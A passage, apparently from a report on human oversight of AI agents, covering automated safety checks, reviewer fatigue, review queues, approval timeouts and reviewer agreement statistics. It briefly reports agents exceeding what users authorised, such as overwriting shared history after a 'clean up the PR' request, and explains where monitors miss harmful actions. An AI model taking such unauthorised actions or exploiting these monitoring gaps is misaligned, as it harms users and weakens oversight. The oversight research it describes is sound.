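The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some harmful actions that the first stage had stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and adds about one miss, so it is worth having unless a miss is at least roughly 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 100 is harmful, it adds about ten misses, and that threshold falls to about 77 times. The 17% is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

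In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user would help in these cases.

When the check blocks an action, however, it normally returns the reason to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. The software brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and if no user is present at that point, it ends the run. This keeps the number of escalations very low. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent doing harmless work would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect 20 blocks, though three in a row could come sooner if the agent kept retrying the same thing. If the check wrongly allows an action, no block is counted, so people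 can find the mistake only by reviewing the work afterwards.

### When each review makes the next one less reliable

The calculations so far treat a reviewer's hundredth case like the first. Turan's paper also contains a simple model of a reviewer whose attention declines, as Anthropic's testers' seemed to. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action after ℓ reviews is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

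The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of *C* cases. Each further case lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose that *C* is 25 and that 100 actions include five harmful ones. If the reviewer sees all 100, with the harmful ones at positions 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the catch rates are 100%, 90%, 50%, 20% and 20%, so the reviewer misses 2.2 harmful actions on average. Now suppose that a filter sends the reviewer only 40 actions, with four of the harmful ones at positions 5, 15, 25 and 35. The reviewer misses 0.2 of these on average and never sees the fifth, so reviewing fewer actions lowers the total missed from 2.2 to 1.2.

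The improvement depends on the filter. If it had left out two harmful actions instead of one, there would have been at least 2 misses in total, about as bad as reviewing everything. Choosing 40 of the 100 actions at random would be worse, with about 3.1 misses on average, because three of the five harmful actions would typically go unreviewed.

The order of the cases matters just as much, because in this model a review can weaken only the reviews that come after it. If a team sorted all 100 cases by risk and the five harmful ones came within the first 25, the reviewer would catch all five, and reviewing the other 75 would not change that. Four reviewers with 25 cases each would also catch all five. A team can sort finished traces by risk, but not approval prompts, which arrive while the agents work. Escalating too much is therefore a problem with approval prompts.

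Turan applied the model to the 125 scored actions. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through (42%) when the system escalated 64% of all actions. When it escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. Turan makes clear that these are simulation results, not findings about people. The best rate is below 100% because the model assumes that reviewers tire in this way. It also assumes that fresh reviewers never miss anything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Finally, it assumes that reviewers never recover, even after a break.

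Other researchers have built systems that account for changes in a person's reliability. They work on "learning to defer", in which software learns when to classify a case itself and when to hand it to an expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who warm up before they tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, climbs to 95% and then declines towards 50%. The software counts the cases it has handed over and learns to weigh a case's difficulty against the expert's remaining alertness.

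*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents software that checks whether the expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when they were not, without assuming any particular curve. This could work for a reviewer who recovers after lunch. But with agents' work, it often takes weeks to learn whether an approval was right, and some reviewers may never find out. Planted cases with known answers would give faster feedback.

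Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged rose from 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. A tired reviewer may therefore also stop too many cases, whereas Turan assumes that tired reviewers approve too many.

Both systems did better in their tests than methods that assume the expert never changes. The tests used simulated experts, some based on real annotators' records, and tasks such as labelling images or detecting hate speech. We don't yet know whether the systems would help with agents, whose actions often have no agreed correct label.

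### Four ways to fill a queue

When a team reviews an agent's runs after they finish, it usually checks only some of them. It can choose these by risk score, random sample, disagreement between automated graders or user complaint. The invented figures below show what each method might find among 10,000 runs, of which 300 failed.

| How runs enter the queue | Runs reviewed | Failures found | Share that failed |
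|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Random sample | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Disagreement between automated graders | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| User complaint | 100 | 80 | 80% |

A team that wants to find failures should use the other three methods before the random sample, which takes 33 reviews to find one. The methods also find different failures. Users complain about what they notice, so complaints would probably miss a wrong ticket price that looked right. Disagreement between graders shows where they need work, but not where they all make the same mistake. A risk score finds the kinds of failure its designers expected.

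The team can estimate how often the agent fails only from the random sample. Every run has the same chance of entering it, so on average the sample contains failures in the same proportion as the full set. The other methods choose runs partly because they look like failures. The team can't calculate the true 3% failure rate from the 30% in the risk queue without knowing how many failures lie outside that queue, which is what it is trying to find out. Trends in these queues are also unreliable, since complaints may double because the agent got worse or because someone made the complaint button bigger.

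A team can combine the methods if it still chooses some runs at random. It could review all 500 high-risk runs and a random 2% of the other 9,500. If the 190 sampled runs contained three failures, each would represent 50, giving an estimate of 150 failures among the other runs. Adding the 150 among the high-risk runs would bring the total to 300. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three sampled failures. Even the plain sample of 200 with six failures is compatible with a true failure rate between about 1.4% and 6.4%.

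Random selection also doesn't correct reviewers' mistakes. If 3% of runs are failures, and reviewers catch 60% of those but wrongly fail 5% of sound runs, they will report a failure rate of about 6.7%.

Commercial tools support most of these methods. In Datadog, a team sets a filter, such as runs that failed an automated evaluation, and a sampling rate of up to 5%. With that filter, reviewers get a random sample of the failed runs, not of all the agent's runs. A queue holds at most 1,000 records, and sampling pauses when it is full. If 10,000 runs a day match the filter, sampling 5% of them would fill a new queue in two days. Any failure rate calculated from that queue would describe only those two days, even if the team took a month to review the records.

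LangSmith, a similar product from LangChain, has rules that send runs with errors or low user scores to a queue. It can also add whole conversations, which helps when a fault appears only over several turns. In Langfuse, teams add traces by hand or with a program. They therefore have to do their own random sampling, and people who try to pick traces at random by hand tend to pick interesting ones.

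### Which case comes first

Waiting cases are better ordered by how much a prompt review can still change than by how serious they are. Suppose one agent published a confidential file last week and hundreds of people have copied it, while another deleted a small database whose last backup will be overwritten at midnight. The leak is the worse incident, but the database should be reviewed first, because a few hours' delay makes little difference to the leak and would make the database impossible to recover.

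Besanson compares the expected wait for review with an action's reversibility window, the time in which someone can still undo the action without the cost rising. If the wait is longer than the window, review comes too late, and the team has to add reviewers, block the action or refuse it when time runs out. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, but by the same queueing formula, the wait would grow if this sent more cases to the same reviewers.

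When cases have no fixed deadline, Smith's rule, from the 1950s, gives the review order with the lowest total loss from delay. Each case's score is its loss per minute of delay divided by its review time in minutes, and the highest score goes first. For example, a trace that takes 30 minutes to review and causes a loss of 6 units per minute until it is resolved scores 0.2. An approval prompt that takes 1 minute and causes a loss of 1 unit per minute scores 1. Reviewing the prompt first gives a total loss of 187 units, compared with 211 if the trace goes first.

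Smith's rule assumes that every case needs the person, but agents sometimes escalate questions they could have answered themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, several agents share one person, and each agent lacks a piece of information. An agent can ask the person, search existing records or carry on with other parts of its task. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated separately for each task always gives the best order.

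They show this with three tasks. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer its question. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. Adding C reverses that order. The person should then answer B first while A's agent searches, because A's agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C.

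Getting this wrong makes little difference in the example, 0.6% in the first case and 4% in the second, so a simple ranking may be good enough for many teams. A more useful finding in practice is that an agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. In the model, the person always answers correctly and takes the same time over each question, so the model is better suited to questions about preferences than to judging whether an action is dangerous.

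Review tools help less with ordering cases than with selecting them. Reviewers move through items one after another in Langfuse, Datadog and the Databricks queues described in *Collect structured human feedback with review queues*. A team that wants urgent cases seen first will probably need to put them in a separate queue.

### Who reviews it

When the most expert reviewer can't take every case that needs expertise, that reviewer should take the ones where their advantage over the others is largest. Suppose that Ana catches 90% of faulty payments and 80% of data leaks, while Ben catches 50% of the payments and 70% of the leaks. Ten of each are waiting, and each reviewer has time for ten cases. Ana is better at both, but she should take the payments because her advantage is 40 percentage points there and only 10 on leaks. They then catch 16 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 13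 if they swap.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes software that assigns fraud alerts in this way. One model estimates whether an alert is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, using past cases each reviewed by only one analyst. An optimiser then distributes the alerts to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, errors cost 8.4% less on average than with the comparison methods.

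Specialisation makes cases wait longer. When the four reviewers each had a separate queue, the average wait was five times as long as when they shared one. Strict assignment therefore makes sense where a specialist catches much more than a colleague would, and a shared queue is better for other cases.

Databricks can put flagged traces in a named reviewer's personal queue or in a shared queue with its own questions. *Queues & Workflow* describes a Future AGI option that gives the next item to whoever has the fewest in progress. LangSmith and Future AGI also let a reviewer reserve an item so that two people don't work on it at once. If the reviewer leaves without finishing, the reservation expires and someone else can take the item. In Future AGI, this happens after an hour by default. Teams can also require several reviewers for one item, which multiplies the work.

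### Putting cases together

Batching replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes several forms of batching in current products. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished pull request. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool lets a user grant a permission for a whole session.

These versions differ in what the reviewer can see. A reviewer can look at every change in a finished pull request, but someone who grants a session-wide permission approves actions the agent has not yet proposed. The permission removes prompts by removing the review, so it is closer to a standing rule than to a batch.

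A true batch is also more likely than a single action to contain something harmful. If 2% of actions are harmful and independent of one another, about 18% of batches of ten contain at least one harmful action. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so this might keep reviewers more alert. But a harmful action is easier to overlook among nine harmless ones than alone on the screen. It would be useful to test which effect is larger. Either way, reviewers should be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole batch. Otherwise, they will feel pressure to approve all ten when only one is doubtful.

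Agents can keep working while a batch or a single request waits for review. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the blocked action and lets the agent continue with other tasks. When the approval arrives, the system carries out the action exactly as the agent proposed it. The reviewer therefore gets what they approved, but circumstances may have changed since the request. If a colleague has added new work to a branch since the agent asked to delete it, the approval is out of date. The system should check for such changes before it acts.

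### When nobody answers

Every approval request needs a rule for what happens if no one responds. In Besanson's main example, an agent may not issue a purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it. If no decision arrives within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. If the system allowed the order instead, there would be no safeguard whenever managers were busiest.

A small increase in requests could turn refusals from occasional to regular. With the company's four reviewers and 100 cases an hour, about 2% of cases would wait more than ten minutes for a reviewer to begin. At 115 cases an hour, about 40% would. The second figure is somewhat too high, because refused requests leave the queue and shorten the wait for the others. If refusals did become regular, the people affected would soon ask for a looser rule.

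Developers set the time limits on approval requests. Documentation from the cloud company Cloudflare gives examples from 30 minutes to seven days, after which the software can reject the request or escalate it. Temporal, a platform for long-running software processes, also supports time limits on approval waits. *Timeout*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework Agno, describes a policy that resolves unanswered requests automatically. An automatic approval would look much like a human one to the agent, so it is worth checking whether the policy approves or rejects these requests.

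Refusing a request can also cause harm. An agent that has switched off an old payment system may be waiting for permission to start the new one. If the request expires, customers can't pay until somebody notices. For work like this, an unanswered request should go to a second person, and the agent should ask before it switches anything off.

A forgotten trace in an after-the-fact queue causes no such emergency, but it may expire before anyone has read it. Datadog keeps a trace for at least 90 days once a reviewer has annotated it, but until then the organisation's normal storage period applies.

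## How far do reviewers agree with one another?

When cases in a shared queue go to whichever reviewer is free, the verdict may depend on the reviewer. A team can measure this by having two or more people review the same cases separately and comparing their answers. High agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, since reviewers can overlook the same problem, such as an estimated ticket price. But if reviewers often disagree, either some of them are wrong or the question has no single right answer.

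### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but two reviewers who pass nearly every case will agree most of the time even if neither reads a trace.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when the same two people judge every case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula,

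κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, if each reviewer kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random. As before, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose that two reviewers agree on 92 of 100 traces. Their kappa depends heavily on which traces they agree about.

| | Mostly sound traces | Half sound, half faulty |
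|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both fail | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first reviewer fails it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second reviewer fails it | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the first column, each reviewer passes 94 traces and fails 6. If they decided independently, both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 of the traces and both would fail 0.06 × 0.06, so they would agree on 88.7% by chance. Their actual agreement is 3.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is 0.29. In the second column, agreement is 42 points above chance, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.84.

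Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more reviewers. Every case needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different cases. The observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that agree. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk, three people judged whether each of 84 agent actions was safe. They were unanimous on 70 and split two to one on the other 14. In a two-to-one split, one pair in three agrees, so the observed agreement is (70 + 14/3) / 84, or 88.9%.

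Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the four. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling the same ratings among the cases. It works with any number of reviewers, even when some skipped some cases, so it suits an ordinary review queue. It can also treat scores of 0 and 3 as a larger disagreement than scores of 0 and 1. Weighted Cohen's kappa does the same for two reviewers.

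### Why rare failures lower kappa

The 0.29 in the first column correctly indicates poor agreement about failures. The two reviewers failed ten traces between them but agreed on only two of those. They also agreed on the 90 traces that both passed, but that helps little if a team reviews traces to find failures.

However, kappa also falls when failures become rarer, even if the reviewers work exactly as before. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 90% of failures, wrongly fail 5% of sound traces, and make mistakes independently of each other. If half the traces are faulty, the reviewers agree on 86% of traces and their kappa is 0.72. If 2% are faulty, they agree on 90% and their kappa is 0.23. Kappa therefore depends on both the reviewers and the mix of traces, so a value from a benchmark in which half the traces are faulty will not carry over to a queue in which nearly all are sound.

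In *BAIT* (2026), a study of news articles, two annotators looked for appeals to what everyone else is doing. One found them in three of 50 articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 articles, but kappa was only 0.23. These figures imply that only one article was marked by both.

Kappa is also imprecise when failures are rare. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the first column of the table runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the second. A team with a hundred traces and only a handful of failures can barely tell whether its reviewers agree.

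Kappa doesn't show which reviewer is stricter either. If the second reviewer alone had failed all eight disputed traces in the first column, kappa would be 0.31, almost the same as before, but the first reviewer would have failed 2 traces and the second 10. The four counts are therefore worth publishing alongside kappa.

Many papers describe the agreement score with a word. Under the Landis–Koch convention, which *Coherence Collapse* (2026) follows, scores above 0.6 and up to 0.80 are "substantial" and those from 0.81 are "almost perfect". *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) calls the same ranges "good" and "very good", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls anything above 0.6 generally acceptable. These labels are conventions and don't account for how serious the consequences of a disagreement are. The label for the two imaginary reviewers with a 90% catch rate drops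 from "substantial" to "fair" only because their agent improved.

### Did the task succeed?

People agree fairly well on whether an agent completed a task, at least when they have a list of requirements to check. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop applications. Ten graduate students read the actions and screenshots from each run and marked every requirement as met or not. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

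| Agent | Agreement on full success | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 81% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 53% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 90% |

Reviewers agreed most often about OpenCUA, but its kappa is not the highest, probably because it almost never succeeded. Rare successes lower kappa in the same way as rare failures.

These figures may contain an error, because the percentages for Qwen and EvoCUA are identical to those Hu and colleagues give elsewhere for agreement between people and a language model. A copying mistake seems more likely than a coincidence. The students also marked the step that caused each failure and the type of error, but Hu and colleagues report agreement between people only on whether the agent succeeded.

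Agreement is much lower when people grade how good the work was. For *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, annotators scored each run's helpfulness from 0 to 3. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 49.6% of the time and were within one point of each other, counting exact matches, 68.2% of the time.

### Which step caused the failure?

For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. Two of four annotators labelled each run, both starting from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They marked three points: the error that decided the outcome, the moment after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for all three. Across the study's main labels, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

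The 0.94 comes from a weighted measure, which treats steps 7 and 8 as nearly the same answer in failed runs that averaged 42 steps. It is not the percentage of cases in which annotators chose the same step. The weighting is reasonable for describing when runs go wrong, but it is less helpful for deciding which command to blame, because a decisive error at step 7 may have nothing to do with the command at step 8.

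*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) required an exact match. Three annotators picked the earliest step that directly caused each failure, in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and coding runs averaging 120. They also labelled the phase of work where the error occurred, such as planning or verification, and whether the error contradicted the task, the earlier history, or something within the same step.

| Judgement | Customer-service runs | Coding runs |
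|---|---|---|
| Step that caused the failure | 91.2% (kappa 0.91) | 66.7% (kappa 0.67) |
| Phase of work | 84.0% (kappa 0.73) | 61.8% (kappa 0.42) |
| What the error contradicted | 68.9% (kappa 0.41) | 52.4% (kappa 0.38) |

The annotators labelled 110 coding runs, but the agreement figures exclude the 24 in which all three chose different steps. Including those runs would lower agreement on the step from 67% to about 52%. The coding runs were four times as long as the others and more technical, so length may not be the only reason annotators disagreed more on them.

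Other studies of failed runs fall between these extremes. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), two raters examined 60 failed attempts by agents to fix security flaws. In 75% of cases, they agreed on which edit, if any, had introduced the fault (kappa 0.58). *Repair or Resample?* (2026) covers 536 failures in multi-agent systems. All three annotators chose the same point of failure in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. Both figures describe the same labels, so it matters which one appears in a paper's summary.

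### What kind of error was it?

The answer depends on how many kinds there are and how clearly someone has drawn the lines between them. For Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a second annotator labelled 150 failures without seeing the first person's labels or any model's suggestions. Kappa was:

- 0.71 for the source of the failure
- 0.69 for the stage of the work
- 0.67 for the capability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out an action
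- 0.65 for the specific type, from a list of 65

The source of a failure can be hard to judge because different faults look alike. A tool call may fail because the agent supplied a bad argument, which counts as the agent's failure, or because an outside service was down, which does not. If the service returned a garbled reply and the agent never checked it, the failure is mixed.

Agreement of 0.65 across 65 types is impressive, but the annotators had to classify failures rather than find them, so the result does not show how well people recognise a failure. Each case was a short account of a single fault, extracted from a GitHub issue or pull request, sometimes with the fix included. The second annotator also reviewed 50 steps that were not failures, but Li and colleagues give no agreement figure for those.

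People agreed far less on fine distinctions in raw traces. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two people label 90 excerpts at three levels of detail. The labels describe what the agent was doing, such as planning or evaluating, whether or not the action was a mistake.

| Level | Categories | Agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 85.9% | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.91) |
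| Sub-action | 46 | 48.4% | 0.44 (0.32 to 0.56) |
| Finest level | 120 | 29.7% | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) |

The chance-corrected score of 0.27 is close to the 0.29 in the worked example but has a different cause. In the worked example, the reviewers agreed on 92% of traces, and most of that agreement could have been chance. Here, the two people chose different labels for 70% of the excerpts. With 120 categories, chance agreement is only about 4%, so correcting for it makes little difference.

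A short list doesn't guarantee agreement either. *TRAJDEBUG* had only three answers for what an error contradicted, and kappa was about 0.4. Zhao, Li and colleagues had nine root causes and reached 0.83, with annotators who shared a draft. The boundaries between those causes can still be debatable. In one of their examples, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found" (a program is missing) and concluded that it lacked permission to do the task. They classify this as a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unverified assumption, but their category for misinterpreting an error message seems to fit just as well.

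Reviewers may find it easier to classify the harm from an agent's error than how the agent failed. *ATBench* (2026) compared graduate students' labels for 50 unsafe runs with the benchmark's final labels. One student matched 88% of the labels for real-world harm but 70% of those for how the agent had failed. Another matched 80% and 60%.

Disagreements also add up when a diagnosis has several parts. In *Repair or Resample?*, pairs of annotators agreed on the main category in 89.9% of cases (kappa 0.62), but all three annotators gave the same full diagnosis in only 39.2%.

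### Was the action too risky?

Reviewers responding to an approval prompt have to judge whether an agent's action is unsafe, and the evidence on agreement is weakest for this judgement. Several studies measured whether people agree on it, but most gave them written rules to apply.

Reviewers can agree very closely when they have detailed rules. Two specialists for *LPS-Bench* (2026) judged 216 runs against safety criteria written for each case and agreed on 210 (97.2%). Experts trained for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82 when flagging harmful steps. *AURA-Eval* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 on whether an action was safe.

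Reviewers can agree even on actions that appear borderline. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals independently labelled the outputs of phone-operating agents as safe, unsafe or failed. They agreed on 34 of 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75, though the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.91.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found less agreement. Pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had stayed within its authority throughout a four-turn run, and they agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80%). The paper doesn't report kappa, but with two possible answers and 80% agreement, kappa could not be much above 0.6, and it would be lower if most of the runs were safe or most were unsafe.

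The annotators for *AgentBoundary* gave tool calls the same risk score, from 0 to 3, in 91.5% of comparisons. This figure is also not corrected for chance, and agreement would be easy if most calls deserved a 0. Scores were within one point of each other in 91.7% of comparisons, barely more than the share that matched exactly, so annotators who disagreed almost always differed by two or three points. One person saw little or no danger where another saw serious danger, and averaging their scores would misrepresent both views.

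These studies mostly measure whether people agree that an action broke a known rule. A person answering an approval prompt has to decide whether an action should go ahead, which also depends on what the user wants and how much risk they will accept. *AURA-Eval* dropped four samples because they contained no clear user request. The request to "clean up old branches" is similarly ambiguous, but a reviewer would still have to make a decision about it.

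*DelegationBench* (2026) comes closer to the decision a reviewer makes in a real prompt. Three computer science students saw 156 proposed actions, each with the user's instruction and some context. They chose whether the agent should act, ask for approval, request missing information or refuse. A majority chose acting in 69 cases and asking for approval in 71. In seven cases, no answer had a majority. *DelegationBench* treats the labels as an informed reference point, not as the truth.

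The largest set of similar judgements comes from *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests and answers that included images rather than agents' actions. Two annotators decided whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse each case, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were between a warning and a review. In the rest, at least one annotator chose to allow or refuse the case outright.

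Ordinary users can disagree much more. In Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, 12 of 34 people asked to approve each action separately let the assistant read their private messages. Two of them chosen at random would have given the same answer 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Neither answer is necessarily a mistake, because people value their privacy differently. In the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, permission decisions also depended on whether an action could be undone and whether the user could work out afterwards what had happened. Turan's paper includes a kappa of 0.52 for decisions about agents' actions, but it measures agreement between language models playing different personas, not between people.

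The studies used different traces, rules and mixes of cases, so we can't conclude from their kappas that people judge risk more consistently than they classify errors. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the same people judged the same runs. *TRAJDEBUG* shows that people can agree on where a run went wrong and still disagree about how to describe the error. No comparable study seems to have measured agreement on success, cause, error type and acceptable risk using the same traces.

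### Why a working queue may have less agreement

The annotators in these studies usually had training that a busy reviewer may not get. Li and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, before they clarified the categories. *How2Everything* (2026), in which annotators looked for critical mistakes in how-to instructions, also started with low agreement, an alpha of 0.27. A team that writes a few questions for its queue and starts reviewing the same day will probably see agreement closer to these early figures.

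A study may also measure agreement on material that is tidier than real traces. Before labelling their trace excerpts, Gao and colleagues tested the categories on 20 sentences describing what agents do, taken from research papers. Kappa for the 46 sub-actions was 0.72 on those sentences and 0.44 on the traces. The first figure is rough because the sample is so small, but a researcher's summary of an agent's behaviour is bound to be easier to label than the behaviour itself.

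Many annotators also knew that the run had failed. Those who chose the decisive step for *TRAJDEBUG* had details of the failed tests or unmet conditions. In an earlier part of the study, three people judged whether each of 1,373 steps from failed runs contained an error, with a kappa of 0.54. Reviewers working through a queue have a harder job, because they don't know whether there is any error to find.

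Shared drafts can also inflate agreement, because two people who accept the same suggestion agree even if neither would have thought of it alone. This affects the results from Zhao, Li and colleagues. It also affects the *TRAJDEBUG* figures for the decisive step, since the *TRAJDEBUG* annotators saw suggestions from three models.

Some differences between a team's review queue and a benchmark make agreement easier in the queue. Colleagues who review one product every day know its rules and its usual faults, while a benchmark annotator may meet a new kind of task in every trace. The colleagues may also only have to choose between pass and fail, rather than among 65 types of error. A team can measure its own agreement by having two people review the same cases without seeing each other's decisions. The sample should include many more failures than a random sample of the queue would, or the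 estimate of kappa will be too imprecise to be useful.

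## How can reviewers be made more consistent?

Once a team knows how often its reviewers disagree, it needs to find out why, because different causes need different remedies. If two reviewers read the trace of the branch deletion and only one fails it, there are three likely reasons.

| Cause | What happened | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rubric | One reviewer counts a branch as old after a month without changes, the other after six months | Both can defend their answers from the written criteria | Define "old" |
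| Slip | One reviewer did not notice that the branches were on the shared server | The reviewer changes the answer after seeing the command again | A second look or a clearer display |
| Different tolerance of risk | Both know that the branches can be restored, but only one thinks the agent should have asked first | They agree on the facts and definitions but still give different answers | A decision by whoever is responsible for the server, or a record of both views |

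### Splitting one question into several

The question "Was the deletion appropriate?" invites all three kinds of disagreement at once. A team could replace it with five narrower questions:

- Did the user say anywhere that remote branches were included?
- Had every deleted branch gone six months without a change?
- Did the agent check whether anyone was still using the branches?
- Can someone restore each branch from a surviving copy?
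- Should the agent have asked first?

Reviewers can look up the answers to the first four questions, as long as the rubric lets them answer "cannot tell". The last question asks for a judgement about risk. If two reviewers differ only on that question, the team knows that they disagree about risk.

Under the annotation guide for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, annotators decide whether a task is valid enough to evaluate before they judge what the agent attempted and completed at each step. Otherwise, one reviewer might fail an agent on a task that another considers impossible.

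A rubric also needs rules about what counts as evidence. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), annotators could mark a requirement as met only if they found positive evidence, and an agent's plan to do something did not count as evidence that it had done it. Without such a rule, one reviewer may accept an agent's statement that all tests passed while another looks for the command that ran them.

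*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends several narrow yes-or-no judgements over one vague score because they reveal more about what went wrong, but notes that they require more expert labelling. Small disagreements add up across these judgements, as they do across the parts of a diagnosis. If two reviewers agree on each of five questions 95% of the time and their disagreements are unrelated, they will give the same five answers in only 77% of cases.

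### Practice cases and revised definitions

In a pilot, reviewers label the same small batch separately, discuss their differences and revise the rubric before the main work starts. In *Counsel* (2026), three annotators checked errors that models had flagged in agents' traces. All three labelled the same first 15 traces, then worked alone while a senior annotator periodically reviewed some of their decisions.

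Reviewers can also practise on cases with agreed answers. The documentation for Potato, an open-source annotation tool, gives an example with five practice traces, immediate feedback and a pass mark of 80%. Five traces are enough for an introduction but too few for a reliable test, because a reviewer who is right 60% of the time has a 34% chance of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has an 8% chance of failing.

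The discussion should lead to changes in the written definitions. Li and colleagues had a low kappa in their pilot, and it roughly doubled after they clarified their categories. MAST (2025), a list of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, was refined through repeated agreement studies and reached a kappa of 0.88.

Other people may not agree as closely when they use the same definitions. *Repair or Resample?* adapted its four categories from MAST, and its annotators practised beforehand, but kappa was only 0.37 for repeated or stalled progress, a category that combines two of MAST's. The merger and the different traces may explain some of the disagreement. But people who have discussed a definition for several rounds may also share an understanding that never made it into the text. A finished rubric is therefore worth testing on someone who missed the discussions.

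Reviewers had difficulty deciding when repetition becomes a fault. Their low agreement prompted an explicit rule that repetition counts as a fault only once it is clear from the trace that the current plan cannot succeed. One justified retry does not count, and neither does a retry with new information. There is no agreement figure for this category under the new rule.

Practice alone may not make reviewers more consistent if the problem is the definition they are applying. Before the main labelling for *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students practised on 100 failed runs. In 310 later comparisons, pairs of students chose the same step as the root cause only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The practice had improved how they searched the runs and recorded evidence, but the definition of a root cause stayed the same.

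### Standards that change during the work

Reviewers often discover what they care about only after seeing some cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine people graded a model's attempts to extract names from social media posts. Several wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs that were mostly proper nouns.

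When reviewers change their standard partway through, earlier grades may no longer match it. If a team relaxes a rule after 300 of 500 cases, the agent's pass rate may rise even though its work hasn't changed. One participant in the study twice gave an output a bad grade, against their own judgment, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Reviewers can instead regrade the earlier cases. Narrow questions reduce this work, because a change to the definition of "old", for example, affects only the answers to the question that uses it.

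When reviewers change a standard, the new one isn't necessarily better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are adapting to the particular outputs in front of them. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. A team can guard against this by checking the revised rule against the purpose of the work and then trying it on new cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises repeating the calibration whenever the rubric, the type of work or the model generation changes.

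### Second reviews and adjudication

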